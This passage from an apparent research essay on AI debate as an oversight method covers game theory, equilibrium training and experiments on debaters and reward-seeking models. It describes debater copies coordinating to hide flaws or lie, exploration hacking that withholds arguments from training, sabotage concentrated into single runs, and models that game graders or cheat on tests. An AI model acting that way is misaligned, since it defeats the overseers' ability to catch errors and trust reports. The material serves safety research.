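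Another reply is to use two copies of one model. The copies have mostly the same beliefs about the world and have learned the same goal from training, so they are less likely to disagree about the odds or what counts as winning.

### Copies that expect each other to choose alike

Using copies raises a different problem, because an AI may treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose. Suppose both copies have proposed plans with the same flaw, and each decides whether to report it without seeing the other's decision. If only one copy reports the flaw, the judge declares that copy the winner. Otherwise, the judge tosses a coin to pick the winner. Each copy also gains w if neither reports the flaw. The table shows one copy's payoffs.

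| | Other copy reports | Other copy stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the flaw | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stays silent | 0 | 0.5 + w |

If w is below 0.5, reporting is the dominant strategy. An AI that treats the other copy's decision as fixed will report the flaw, whether it plays maximin or maximizes expected value. Under causal decision theory, the AI treats that decision as fixed because its own choice has no effect on it.

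Evidential decision theory tells an agent to consider what its choice indicates as well as what it causes. Suppose the AI thinks that, whichever option it picks, the copy will pick the same one with probability r. Reporting then averages 1 − 0.5r and silence averages (0.5 + w)r, so the AI stays silent if

r > 1/(1 + w).

The AI has to be more than 80% sure that the copy will match its choice when w = 0.25, and more than 99% sure when w = 0.01. The two copies face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if neither is selfish than if both are.

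If the payoffs are strictly zero-sum, w is zero and silence is never better than reporting. But an AI that is certain its copy will make the same choice expects a payoff of 0.5 either way, so it sees no reward for reporting the flaw. The same is true of honesty in general. If both copies always do the same thing and the rules treat them alike, each wins half the time whether they tell the truth or lie. Even a slight preference for lying could then lead them to lie.

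Such near-certainty may be rare, because copies that see different prompts, defend different answers or sample their words at random will often make different choices. If the copies take turns, the last to speak already knows what the other did, so its own choice gives it no new evidence about that. When the first copy has stayed silent, reporting the flaw is worth 1 and silence only 0.5 + w. But an AI that follows whatever policy would have been best for both copies before the debate began would still stay silent.

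Taking turns also has a drawback. Carro and colleagues compared debates in which both sides submitted their arguments at once with debates in which one side could read the other's argument before replying, and found that the second format significantly favored whoever spoke last.

### When others respond to a quantilizer

A quantilizer's beliefs about other agents can change how it ranks its actions, but its safety bound holds for any ranking. The danger comes from other agents' beliefs about the quantilizer, because if they learn its policy, they may change how much harm its actions do.

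The bound covers an opponent that can only move a fixed harm from one action to another. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's *Adversarial Offer* (2021) is a useful test. In the version from *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), an agent can pay to take one of two boxes. A predictor has already guessed which box the agent would take, left it empty and put $3 in the other.

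Suppose a box costs $1 and the base distribution is a coin toss between the boxes. The predictor can't foresee the toss, so the agent misses the $3 half the time and gains $0.50 on average. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 whose utility function slightly favors the left box takes it every time. The predictor leaves that box empty, so the quantilizer loses $1 every time. Missing the $3 costs the quantilizer $3 on average, compared with $1.50 under the base distribution. This is exactly the doubling that the bound allows, because one box is empty under either policy.

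An opponent that adds new harm can invalidate the comparison with the base. In the earlier server example, the engineers change provider 5% of the time and a quantilizer with q = 10% does so 50% of the time. Suppose an attacker can prepare an attack on the new provider at a cost of 10. If the company has switched, the attack earns the attacker 60 and costs the company 100.

| | Engineers | Quantilizer |
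|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing provider | 5% | 50% |
| Attacker's average income from an attack | 3 | 30 |
| Does the attacker prepare? | No | Yes |
| Company's average loss from the attack | 0 | 50 |

The engineers' record shows no losses from such attacks, so ten times their recorded loss is still zero. Yet the quantilizer loses 50 on average, which nearly cancels its average saving of 55.

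The inequality behind the bound is still true if both sides use the same costs. With the attack prepared, the engineers would have lost 5 on average, and the quantilizer loses ten times that. But the designers never observed those costs, because nobody had a reason to attack while the engineers were choosing. Let c_B be the costs when people act and c_Q the costs when others have adapted to the quantilizer. The theorem gives

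quantilizer's average of c_Q ≤ (1/q) × base's average of c_Q,

while past data reveal only the base's average of c_B. To use the bound, the designers have to estimate how other agents will respond.

In this example, a less selective quantilizer would be better. The attacker prepares only if the chance of a switch is above one in six. With q = 1/3, the quantilizer switches provider 15% of the time, so the attack isn't worth preparing. Its average saving falls from 55 to 43.5, but it avoids the loss of 50. A designer who looked only at the engineers' record would have no reason to choose the less selective quantilizer.

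*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) builds this kind of response into the agent's problem. The environment sees the agent's policy p and then sets a cost C(x) for each action x, but it pays a price for high costs. The agent chooses p to achieve

max over p of (min over C of the sum of p(x)[U(x) − C(x)] + p₀(x)e^(βC(x))),

where p₀ is a reference distribution and β determines how fast the environment's price rises. The environment's best reply charges more for actions that the agent has made more likely relative to p₀. At the solution, every action has the same utility after costs, so the agent would gain nothing by shifting to another action.

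The agent's resulting policy takes each action x with probability proportional to p₀(x)e^(βU(x)). The agent spreads its choices over many actions, and the weight it gives an action rises smoothly with utility, with no cutoff like a quantilizer's. In the server example with β = 0.05, it would change provider about 16% of the time, slightly too rarely to attract the attacker. It would also delete the backups about 15% of the time, compared with 10% for the quantilizer with q = 10% and 3% for the one with q = 1/3.

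## Does training produce equilibrium play?

Training could bring a debater's behavior close to a maximin strategy just by rewarding whatever wins, even if the debater never reasons about worst cases. Every equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game is also a maximin strategy, so if training ends near an equilibrium, a safety argument could rely on the debater's behavior without assuming anything about how it chooses. The argument would still need evidence that training ends there.

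### Learning without regret

Game theorists measure how well a player learns by its *regret*. This is the total payoff the player would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, minus what it actually earned. Suppose an opponent plays rock 50 times, paper 30 times and scissors 20 times, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Playing paper every time would have earned 50 − 20 = 30. A player that earned 10 has a regret of 20, or 0.2 per round.

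A learning method is *no-regret* if its regret per round shrinks towards zero against any opponent. A player using such a method averages at least its security level, minus a gap that shrinks towards zero. This is because the best fixed action does at least as well against the opponent's average play as a maximin strategy, which earns at least the security level. The guarantee holds in any game, even if the player doesn't know the opponent's payoffs or consider its own worst case.

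When both players of a zero-sum game learn this way, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' average strategies, g the first player's average payoff, and r₁ and r₂ the players' regrets per round. By the definition of regret,

max over x of u(x, ȳ) ≤ g + r₁ and min over y of u(x̄, y) ≥ g − r₂.

The gap between the two left sides is the combined exploitability of the average strategies, so that exploitability is at most r₁ + r₂.

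The players' current strategies may never converge. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both choose rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. Against this mix, paper earns 0.4 on average, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.4. A common learning rule multiplies each move's probability by a factor that rises with that move's payoff. Both players therefore drift towards paper, then scissors, then back to rock.

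If the steps are very small, the product of the three probabilities stays constant under this rule. It starts at 0.024 and would be 0.037 at equilibrium, so the players circle the equilibrium without reaching it. An opponent that knew a player's current mix could always win at least 0.2 per round on average, and at some points more than 0.4. But each player's mix, averaged over many cycles, is one third of each move, which no opponent can exploit. With larger steps of a fixed size, the players spiral outwards and become easier to exploit.

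This matters because developers usually deploy the last version of a model from training. To get the average strategy, they could save versions throughout training and pick one at random for each debate, though this would sometimes mean using an early, weak version. Averaging the numbers inside the networks would not produce the average strategy.

A dominant strategy removes the cause of the cycling, because training favors it whatever the opponent does. In the block-sensitivity protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for a proposer with a right answer, although the honest proposer's reward advantage over a liar can be as small as 1 in 64.

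### Debates too large to enumerate

Standard no-regret methods keep a score for every action. This is impossible when an action is a paragraph of text, because a statement n bits long can take N = 2^n forms, and n may be in the thousands. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies learning in games of this size.

Each player has an *oracle*, a procedure that finds the best response to all the opponent's past moves, which an AI model might approximate. Even an exact oracle isn't enough to keep regret low, because a player that always follows it is predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that can work out the oracle's answer wins every round, although repeating some single move would have at least broken even. Earlier work showed that an efficient player's regret with such an oracle can grow with the square root of N, which is 2^500 when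 n is 1,000.

Random noise solves this problem. If the oracle adds a random bonus to each action's score before choosing, regret per round falls in proportion to

√(ln N / T),

where T is the number of rounds. The logarithm makes huge games manageable. For n = 1,000, ln N is about 693, so bringing regret down to 0.01 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1 takes roughly seven million rounds, ignoring a constant factor. That is a lot of debates, but not an astronomical number.

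Chen and colleagues also give a method that limits *internal regret*, the gain a player could have made by replacing one action with another every time it used it. When both players keep internal regret low, play approaches a *correlated equilibrium* even in games that aren't zero-sum. In such an equilibrium, the players' moves may be coordinated, but neither gains by departing from its part. So if two debaters both benefit from hiding a flaw, learning may lead them to coordinate.

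In a small test, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play both debaters and the judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions. Only the debaters saw the passage. After each of up to five rounds, the judge gave them its probability for each answer. The judge picked the right answer more often when the researchers added noise to this feedback and made the debaters sample their words at random. The evidence is weak because the p-value was 0.045 on a one-tailed test, and the researchers compared three versions with the control. Correcting for those three comparisons would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017. The models' weights also stayed fixed, so the test doesn't show where training would lead.

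The theory assumes an oracle that finds the best response among all possible statements. Gradient-based training makes small changes to a network, so it can miss a better argument that is very different from anything the network currently produces.

### What the debate safety case claims

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in a data center with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, returns something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data center. The danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked results. The safety case makes four claims:

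1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The first claim is about the debaters' policies. In a global equilibrium, neither debater could raise its average payoff across debates by switching to any other policy. A *local* equilibrium only rules out improvement through small changes to a policy. Suppose a debater would win more often if it learned to check its opponent's statistics, but its clumsy early attempts would lose. Training that changes its policy in small steps could then stop at a local equilibrium where the debater doesn't challenge bad statistics.

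Buhl and colleagues divide the first claim into three parts. An equilibrium must exist for debaters with realistic computing power, which a proof could establish. Training must have stopped improving the debaters, and the point where it stopped must be close to a global equilibrium, not just a local one.

It is easy to misjudge whether training has stopped improving a model. When a model debates a copy of itself under symmetric rules, each copy wins half the time at every stage of training, so a flat win rate doesn't show whether the model is still improving. Even a real plateau can be temporary. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) trained an agent in a simple grid world and found that its regret fell in abrupt steps as its policy became more complex. A developer who stopped training between steps would have missed the next improvement.

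Showing that training produces equilibrium play is the third part, and the hardest. Buhl and colleagues note that computers can efficiently find equilibria in some games small enough to write out as a table, but they consider this weak evidence about debate. Their main worry is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a certain counterargument because it doesn't want people to learn of it. Training can also fail to reward a strategy simply because the model rarely tries it. If a debater tries an argument once in a million debates, a training run of 100,000 debates has less than a 10% chance of including it.

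### How a developer could test for equilibrium

Buhl and colleagues suggest testing for equilibrium by freezing one debater and continuing to train the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward falls a lot, it was far from equilibrium. This test estimates exploitability directly but gives only a lower bound, because the attacker may not find every weakness with the training it has. If the attacker is a copy of a model that holds back certain arguments, it may hold them back in the test too.

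Buhl and colleagues also suggest sampling many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward further exploration should bring, and studying models deliberately trained to avoid exploring. They also suggest looking inside the network for signs that extra training data would have an unusually large effect. They don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee from any of these methods, which they call a major gap, and they conclude that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques.

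### What an approximate equilibrium permits

Suppose a debater could gain at most ε per debate on average by changing its policy, and that replacing any wrong answer with an honest one would gain it at least δ. Then

share of wrong answers ≤ ε/δ.

If honesty turned every loss into a win, δ would be 1, and an ε of 0.01 would keep wrong answers to 1%. If δ is only 1/64, the same limit requires an ε of about 0.00016. Training therefore has to come much closer to equilibrium when a protocol gives honesty only a slight advantage.

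The limit also doesn't identify which answers are wrong. The safety case therefore treats every error as if it had the worst possible effect, and restricts the system to a setting where a few bad actions can't do unacceptable harm.

Even then, the risk of sabotage depends on how the errors are spread across runs. Suppose each run involves 1,000 actions, one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and successful sabotage takes five bad actions in the same run. If errors are independent, about 0.4% of runs contain five or more. But a policy that takes five bad actions in every fifth run and none in the others has the same error rate, and it sabotages 20% of runs. Resetting the data center makes it harder for the system to build on errors from earlier runs, but doesn't stop it from concentrating errors in a single run.

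Buhl and colleagues add a check on the finished paper. The developers train a separate "checker" version of the model to assess it, hold several debates about whether the paper is sound, and use it only if it passes every debate. If the debaters share a blind spot, though, repeating the debate won't reveal it.

### A superhuman player with a large weakness

Go is a good test of whether strong play implies low exploitability. It is zero-sum, its rules determine the winner without a fallible judge, and AIs play it better than any human. KataGo, a leading Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained other programs to beat it. They first reported these experiments in 2022, and Buhl and colleagues later proposed a similar approach for debaters.

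The first attacker in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" tricked KataGo into passing when ending the game meant losing under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that chooses moves without looking ahead but still plays about as well as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The researchers then barred KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a new attacker that lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched program without lookahead, and more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough lookahead to be superhuman. More lookahead helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

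If two players take each color equally often and both play perfectly, each scores an average of 0.5 per game, counting a win as 1. An opponent that wins 97% of its games against KataGo therefore scores at least 0.47 more per game than it would under perfect play. The largest possible gain is 0.5, so by this measure KataGo was almost maximally exploitable.

The attackers were poor Go players who lost to amateurs, yet they beat KataGo, which beats professionals. Results like this are called non-transitive, and rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Some researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so such cycles would matter less among strong programs. The attacks count against relying on that argument. Wang and colleagues note that self-play tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to discover, but KataGo had rarely, if ever, faced an opponent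 that played this way.

KataGo's developers trained it on examples of the attack, but Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness remained. In 2024, Tom Tseng and several of the same researchers tested three defenses: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none stopped newly trained attackers, most of which found variations on the same ring-capturing strategy.

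Debate could be safer than Go because the debaters keep training, so a debater that loses to a trick can learn to answer it. The honest side may also have a strategy that works against every opponent, as in the newer protocols. But debate could also be more dangerous, because it has far more possible moves than Go and the judge can have blind spots of her own.

### Experiments with language models as debaters

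Most experiments on debate have measured whether it helps a judge find the right answer, not how exploitable the debaters are. In a common design, the debaters can read a story and the judge can't. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that in debates of this kind, language-model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without debate. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

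Those researchers made debaters more persuasive mainly by selecting among several candidate arguments. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael went further in 2024 by training a model to win debates through self-play. A judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. When they instead trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, the judge did not become more accurate as the model improved. This supports the idea that competition pushes persuasion towards truth.

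The advantage has been less reliable when the judge can see as much as the debaters. Buhl and colleagues report that the gains had not carried over to settings where both have the same or nearly the same information. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate beat having a single AI argue for an assigned answer, but its advantage over letting the judge answer alone depended on the task. These settings could be closer to overseeing a very capable AI, because the overseer may have all the evidence and lack only the skill to evaluate it.

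Higher accuracy is at best indirect evidence of equilibrium play. The judge's accuracy can rise because both debaters improved, even if a new opponent could still beat either of them with a trick. An accuracy of 76% or 88% is also far below what the safety case would need. In a 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues showed that models picked the side that suited a described judge. But they studied existing models and didn't train them to debate. In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues list whether debate training reliably reaches equilibrium as an open question.

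### Does training produce players that want to win?

A debater that understands what the judge rewards and seeks that reward should learn good strategies faster in training, and it has no reason to hold back a winning argument. This *reward-seeking* would make the safety case's first claim more plausible. It could weaken the second claim, because the debater would also use a false argument if it predicted that the judge would accept it.

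Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how far models behave this way. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, an ordinary test can't measure this, because a reward-seeker and a model that shares the developers' aims act alike.

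The researchers therefore made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows results for two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training.

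| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference changed the models' behavior by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. On 14 coding tests, the checkpoints also increasingly followed the programming style the grader supposedly preferred over the one users or developers preferred. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, the models' behavior changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, the original version of the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferences by 33 points on average, while a version that had learned to cheat on tests for reward shifted by 86.

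These results come mainly from one training run, and Højmark and colleagues stress that reward-seeking can depend on context. A model may think about graders during tasks that resemble its training and rely on other rules in ordinary conversation. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. So reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking but doesn't always.

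### Which traits spread

The variety of a model's training may help explain the difference. *Physics of RL*, a post with a simple mathematical model, divides a system's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that use a skill specific to the task. Whichever kind gets more reward becomes more common, and each kind improves with practice. With a single task, attempts that use a specific skill can easily become the more common kind. With a thousand varied tasks, the system would need many specific skills, while practice at working out what the grader rewards could help with all of them.

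In this model, more varied training therefore favors reward-seeking, provided that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. The post calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the system when it does think about reward. One commenter objects that the model leaves out the difficulty of learning. If reasoning about the grader works only for a system that already has the specific skill, training may not add that reasoning.

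Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on a range of training pipelines and models and report that it held.

A trait can spread even if it does nothing to earn reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of a trait in an output, and let ω be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that people can read off the output itself,

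change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s.

Suppose half of a debater's arguments sound confident. Confident arguments win 60% of the time and the others win 40%, because the debater tends to sound confident when it is right. If a training step makes winning arguments 1.2 times as likely and losing ones 0.8 times as likely, the share of confident arguments rises to

0.5 × (0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 52%.

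Confidence spreads during training because it happens to accompany winning, even though the judge never rewarded it. Honesty could spread in the same way.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with a hint from a user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The equation closely tracked changes in how much wrong hints influenced the model. This tested whether the equation can account for those changes more than whether it can forecast them, because calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after the step.

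### The case for learned habits

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a trained policy doesn't have to pursue reward. Reward determines how training changes the network, and the resulting network may have no concept of reward. *Physics of RL* accepts this possibility and gives an extreme example, a policy that has memorized a good action for every situation in training. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, asks to what extent trained agents model their environment and to what extent they are a "big bundle of learned heuristics".

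Experiments have produced agents of this kind. In a well-known case cited by Højmark and colleagues, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. The agent learned to run right, and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features of the training tasks drove how the agents behaved in these environments.

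What training produces also depends on how the model behaves at the start. Training can reinforce only what a model already does at least occasionally, and in the toy model from *Physics of RL*, frequent behaviors also get the most practice. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines this "rich-get-richer" pattern. Two debaters trained under identical rules could end up with different habits because they started with different ones.

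The habit view is compatible with equilibrium play. A debater that acts from habit can be as hard to exploit as one that calculates every move, if training has covered the relevant situations. The safety case depends only on how debaters behave, so Buhl and colleagues avoid having to define scheming and instead try to establish that debaters pass up no large reward.

The two kinds of debater may behave differently when conditions change. If a new judge starts accepting a certain false argument, a reward-seeking debater may use it as soon as it learns about the judge, while a debater with honest habits may stay honest until training rewards using the argument. Training during deployment, the safety case's third claim, would eventually teach both to argue for what the new judge accepts, even though she is a worse judge than the old one.

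Designers could find out which kind of debater they have by adapting the test that Højmark and colleagues used. The designers would give two copies of a trained debater opposite beliefs about which answers the judge rewards, then compare how often each copy lies. A large difference would mean that the debater's honesty depends on what it believes about the judge. A small difference would suggest that, at least on the questions in the test, its honesty comes from habit or from a preference for honesty.

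## How do language models play zero-sum games?

Researchers can directly compare a language model's play with equilibrium play in games small enough to solve exactly. The strongest models rarely make a move that would lower their expected score against a perfect opponent. But most models tend to repeat one answer where equilibrium requires them to be unpredictable, so an opponent that knows their habits can exploit them.

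### A game that separates maximin from equilibrium

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play a version of matching pennies. The row player chooses Top or Bottom while the column player chooses Left or Right. The row player gains from a match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and the column player gains from a mismatch. The table shows one version in dollars, with the row player's payoff first.

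| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

Foster set the prize for matching on Top at two, four or eight times a $10 base prize. When it is twice the base prize, the two players' prizes add up to $30 in every cell, so one player's gain is the other's loss and the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. With the larger prizes, the game is not equivalent to a zero-sum game, and maximin and equilibrium give different predictions.

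In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time whatever the prize for Top, because only an even mix leaves the column player indifferent between Left and Right. A maximin row player instead chooses Top less often as that prize rises. In the game above, a row player who chooses Top with probability p averages 10 + 70p dollars against Left and 20 − 10p against Right. The lower of these averages is highest at p = 1/8, which guarantees an average of $18.75.

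The six models did the opposite. When they reasoned before answering, each chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of its replies at the largest prize. A column player that expected this would always choose Right, leaving the row player with $10. Three of the models were mid-sized open-weight models with 27 to 31 billion parameters (Qwen3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). The other three were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, none of which was its maker's strongest model.

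A player can choose Top without having a taste for risk. If it thinks Left and Right are equally likely, it expects $45 from Top and $15 from Bottom. Five of the six Qwen replies that Foster read for the row player assumed these equal odds. They also compared how much less each choice could pay than the other, which in the game above is at most $10 for Top and $70 for Bottom. Three of Gemma's six replies noted that both choices have the same worst payoff and that Top has the higher best payoff. A strict maximin player, which looks only at the worst outcome of each choice, would have no reason to prefer either.

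People choose much as the models did. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* describes an earlier experiment with 50 subjects by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. Row players split about evenly between Top and Bottom when the prizes were symmetric, but 96% chose Top when it offered the largest prize, and 92% chose Bottom when the largest prize was there.

### Knowing the right mix without playing it

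Foster read 28 replies from Qwen and Gemma. In all of them, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. In one, Gemma wrote that it would flip a coin in equilibrium, but chose Top "since I have to pick one."

Average frequencies can hide predictable play. With the smallest prize, the six models chose Top about half the time, as equilibrium requires. But Foster had listed Top first in half of the prompts, and the models nearly always chose whichever action came first. Gemma did so in all 1,440 of its replies as row player, so an opponent that knew the order of the options could have predicted every one.

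In a second task, with no opponent or prizes, Foster asked the models to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 1/3, and another letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal, Qwen and Gemma each chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 of their reasoned replies. Luna chose the less likely letter in six of 960 replies.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, had found the same pattern in eight earlier models. When asked to output 1 with a probability of 49% and 0 otherwise, the models answered 0 almost every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this even at the highest available temperature, the setting at which its choice of words is most random. Yang and Zhang suggest that training on questions with one correct answer makes models less likely to vary their answers.

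The models also played a zero-sum form of matching pennies in which the player trying to match should choose Heads 40% of the time. They could work out the right strategy but didn't follow it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 settled on the likelier option, while three other models deviated in less regular ways. A matching player that always chooses Tails loses $1 a round to an opponent that always chooses Heads, whereas the right mix would break even.

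Models choose differently when they can see their past choices. Foster had six models choose between two letters ten times in a row, with a stated probability of 50% for each letter. Five of the six switched letters between 80% and 99% of the time, so anyone who saw one choice could usually guess the next. All 48 of Gemma's sequences matched the stated probability exactly, with five of each letter, while a fair coin does this in only about a quarter of sequences.

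Smaller models may also be unable to find the equilibrium. Nie and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B payoff tables for zero-sum games and asked it for both players' probabilities, with four attempts at each game. They counted an answer as a success if the two players' combined exploitability was below 20% of the range of payoffs. The model succeeded on every textbook game. On random tables without familiar names, it succeeded in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Giving each player the single action with the best worst case would have succeeded in 72%, 74% and 28% of the same games.

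Training improved these results. After learning from solved games with two or three actions, the model succeeded in 61% of games with five. When Nie and colleagues instead rewarded the model for low exploitability, without showing it any solutions, success averaged 37%, but the three training runs ranged from 14% to 58%. On the first attempt alone, success averaged 33% after training on solved games and 21% after training with the reward. A reward for being hard to exploit can therefore teach a model to approximate equilibrium in games larger than those it trained on, though not reliably.

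### Students and tennis professionals

In a 1987 experiment by Barry O'Neill, pairs of people played 105 rounds of a card game for five cents a round. In each round, both players chose one of four cards. The equilibrium strategy was to play the joker 40% of the time and each of the other cards 20% of the time. In laboratory games like this one, the average frequencies across players are often close to equilibrium, even though individual players depart from it.

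Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, tested whether players in experiments, including O'Neill's, chose each action in the equilibrium proportions and independently of earlier choices. The data failed both tests. Gauriot, Page and Wooders suggest that such failures occur because it is much easier to understand the rules of these games than to understand how to play them well.

Walker and Wooders then studied expert tennis players, who can serve to the opponent's left or right. A predictable serve is easier to return. In equilibrium, the server must win equally often in both directions, since otherwise they could win more points by using the better direction more. Walker and Wooders divided the points from ten professional matches into 40 groups, by match, server and side of the court. The server's two win rates differed significantly in only one group, while chance alone would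 produce about two. The exception was Pete Sampras at the 1995 US Open, who won 61% of points when serving left from one side of the court and 85% when serving right. But even these players changed direction too often for their serves to be random, which is a milder form of the alternation Foster saw in the models.

Models' moves can also depend on who won the last round. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six older models on a modified rock-paper-scissors game in which the equilibrium is to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. The next move depended significantly on the previous result in 63 of 126 model runs and for 36 of 90 people.

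### What a random-number tool fixes

Foster repeated both tasks with a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The models could decide whether to use it and how to turn the number into a choice.

In the task with stated probabilities, the models almost always used the tool. Their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, which is about what perfect randomization would produce with the same number of replies.

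The results were less consistent in matching pennies, where the models had to choose the probabilities themselves. The table shows how often each model chose Top at the largest prize and how much an opponent that had studied its choices could gain. The gains are averages over both roles and all prizes, as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff.

| Model | Top, no tool | Top, with tool | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
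|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95% | 55% | 26% | None detected |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 58% | 24% | None detected |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99% | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 78% | 16% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 99% | 24% | 11% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97% | 53% | 56% | 14% |

The random-number tool helped only when a model used it. Gemma drew a number in 98% of its decisions at the smallest prize but in only 7% at the two larger prizes, where its reasoning usually favored one action. Nemotron used the tool in 94% of decisions at the larger prizes and played the row role well. The tool lets a model randomize, but the model still has to choose the right probabilities. As column player, Nemotron chose Left 31% of the time at the largest prize, when equilibrium required 12.5%.

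### Breaking even against a perfect opponent

Matching pennies is well known, and some models recognized Foster's source. At the middle prize, Gemini named Goeree or Holt in 42% of the row-player replies checked for this. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids familiar games by generating new ones. Its program makes two-player zero-sum card games by combining betting with features such as auctions, card swaps and peeks at an opponent's hand. Twelve models played 50 of these games in more than 40,000 matches. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier deals.

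Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the games and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategies. Five frontier models broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal (95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28). The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal.

The researchers also scored more than 66,000 decisions from the tournament by how many chips each gave up, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra gave up no chips in 99.1% of its decisions, but it rarely randomized where equilibrium play requires it. When the researchers repeated the same prompt ten times in such situations, Astra's answer varied in only 9% of them. GPT-5.4 came closest to the equilibrium frequencies.

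These results are compatible with Foster's because a best response to an equilibrium opponent can be exploitable. In ordinary matching pennies, the equilibrium opponent tosses a fair coin. A player that always chooses Heads breaks even on average against this opponent, and none of its moves is a mistake, but an opponent that notices the habit can win every round.

The same is true of any zero-sum game whose equilibrium requires a mix. Let v be the value of the game and y* the opponent's equilibrium strategy. If a is one of the actions in the player's own equilibrium mix, then

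u(a, y*) = v, but min over y of u(a, y) may be far below v.

A match against y* measures how well a player does against that particular strategy, but exploitability depends on how the player does against the opponent best able to beat it. KataGo's weaknesses went unnoticed for a similar reason until researchers trained opponents to look for them.

In the generated games, an opponent could gain little from a model's failure to randomize its play. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate the gain at 0.02 chips per deal against Astra, 0.06 on average against the top models and 0.13 against the weakest. One likely reason is that the cards, which matching pennies lacks, supply some of the missing randomness. A player that always bets with a king and never with a jack still bets on some deals and not others, and the opponent can't see which card it holds.

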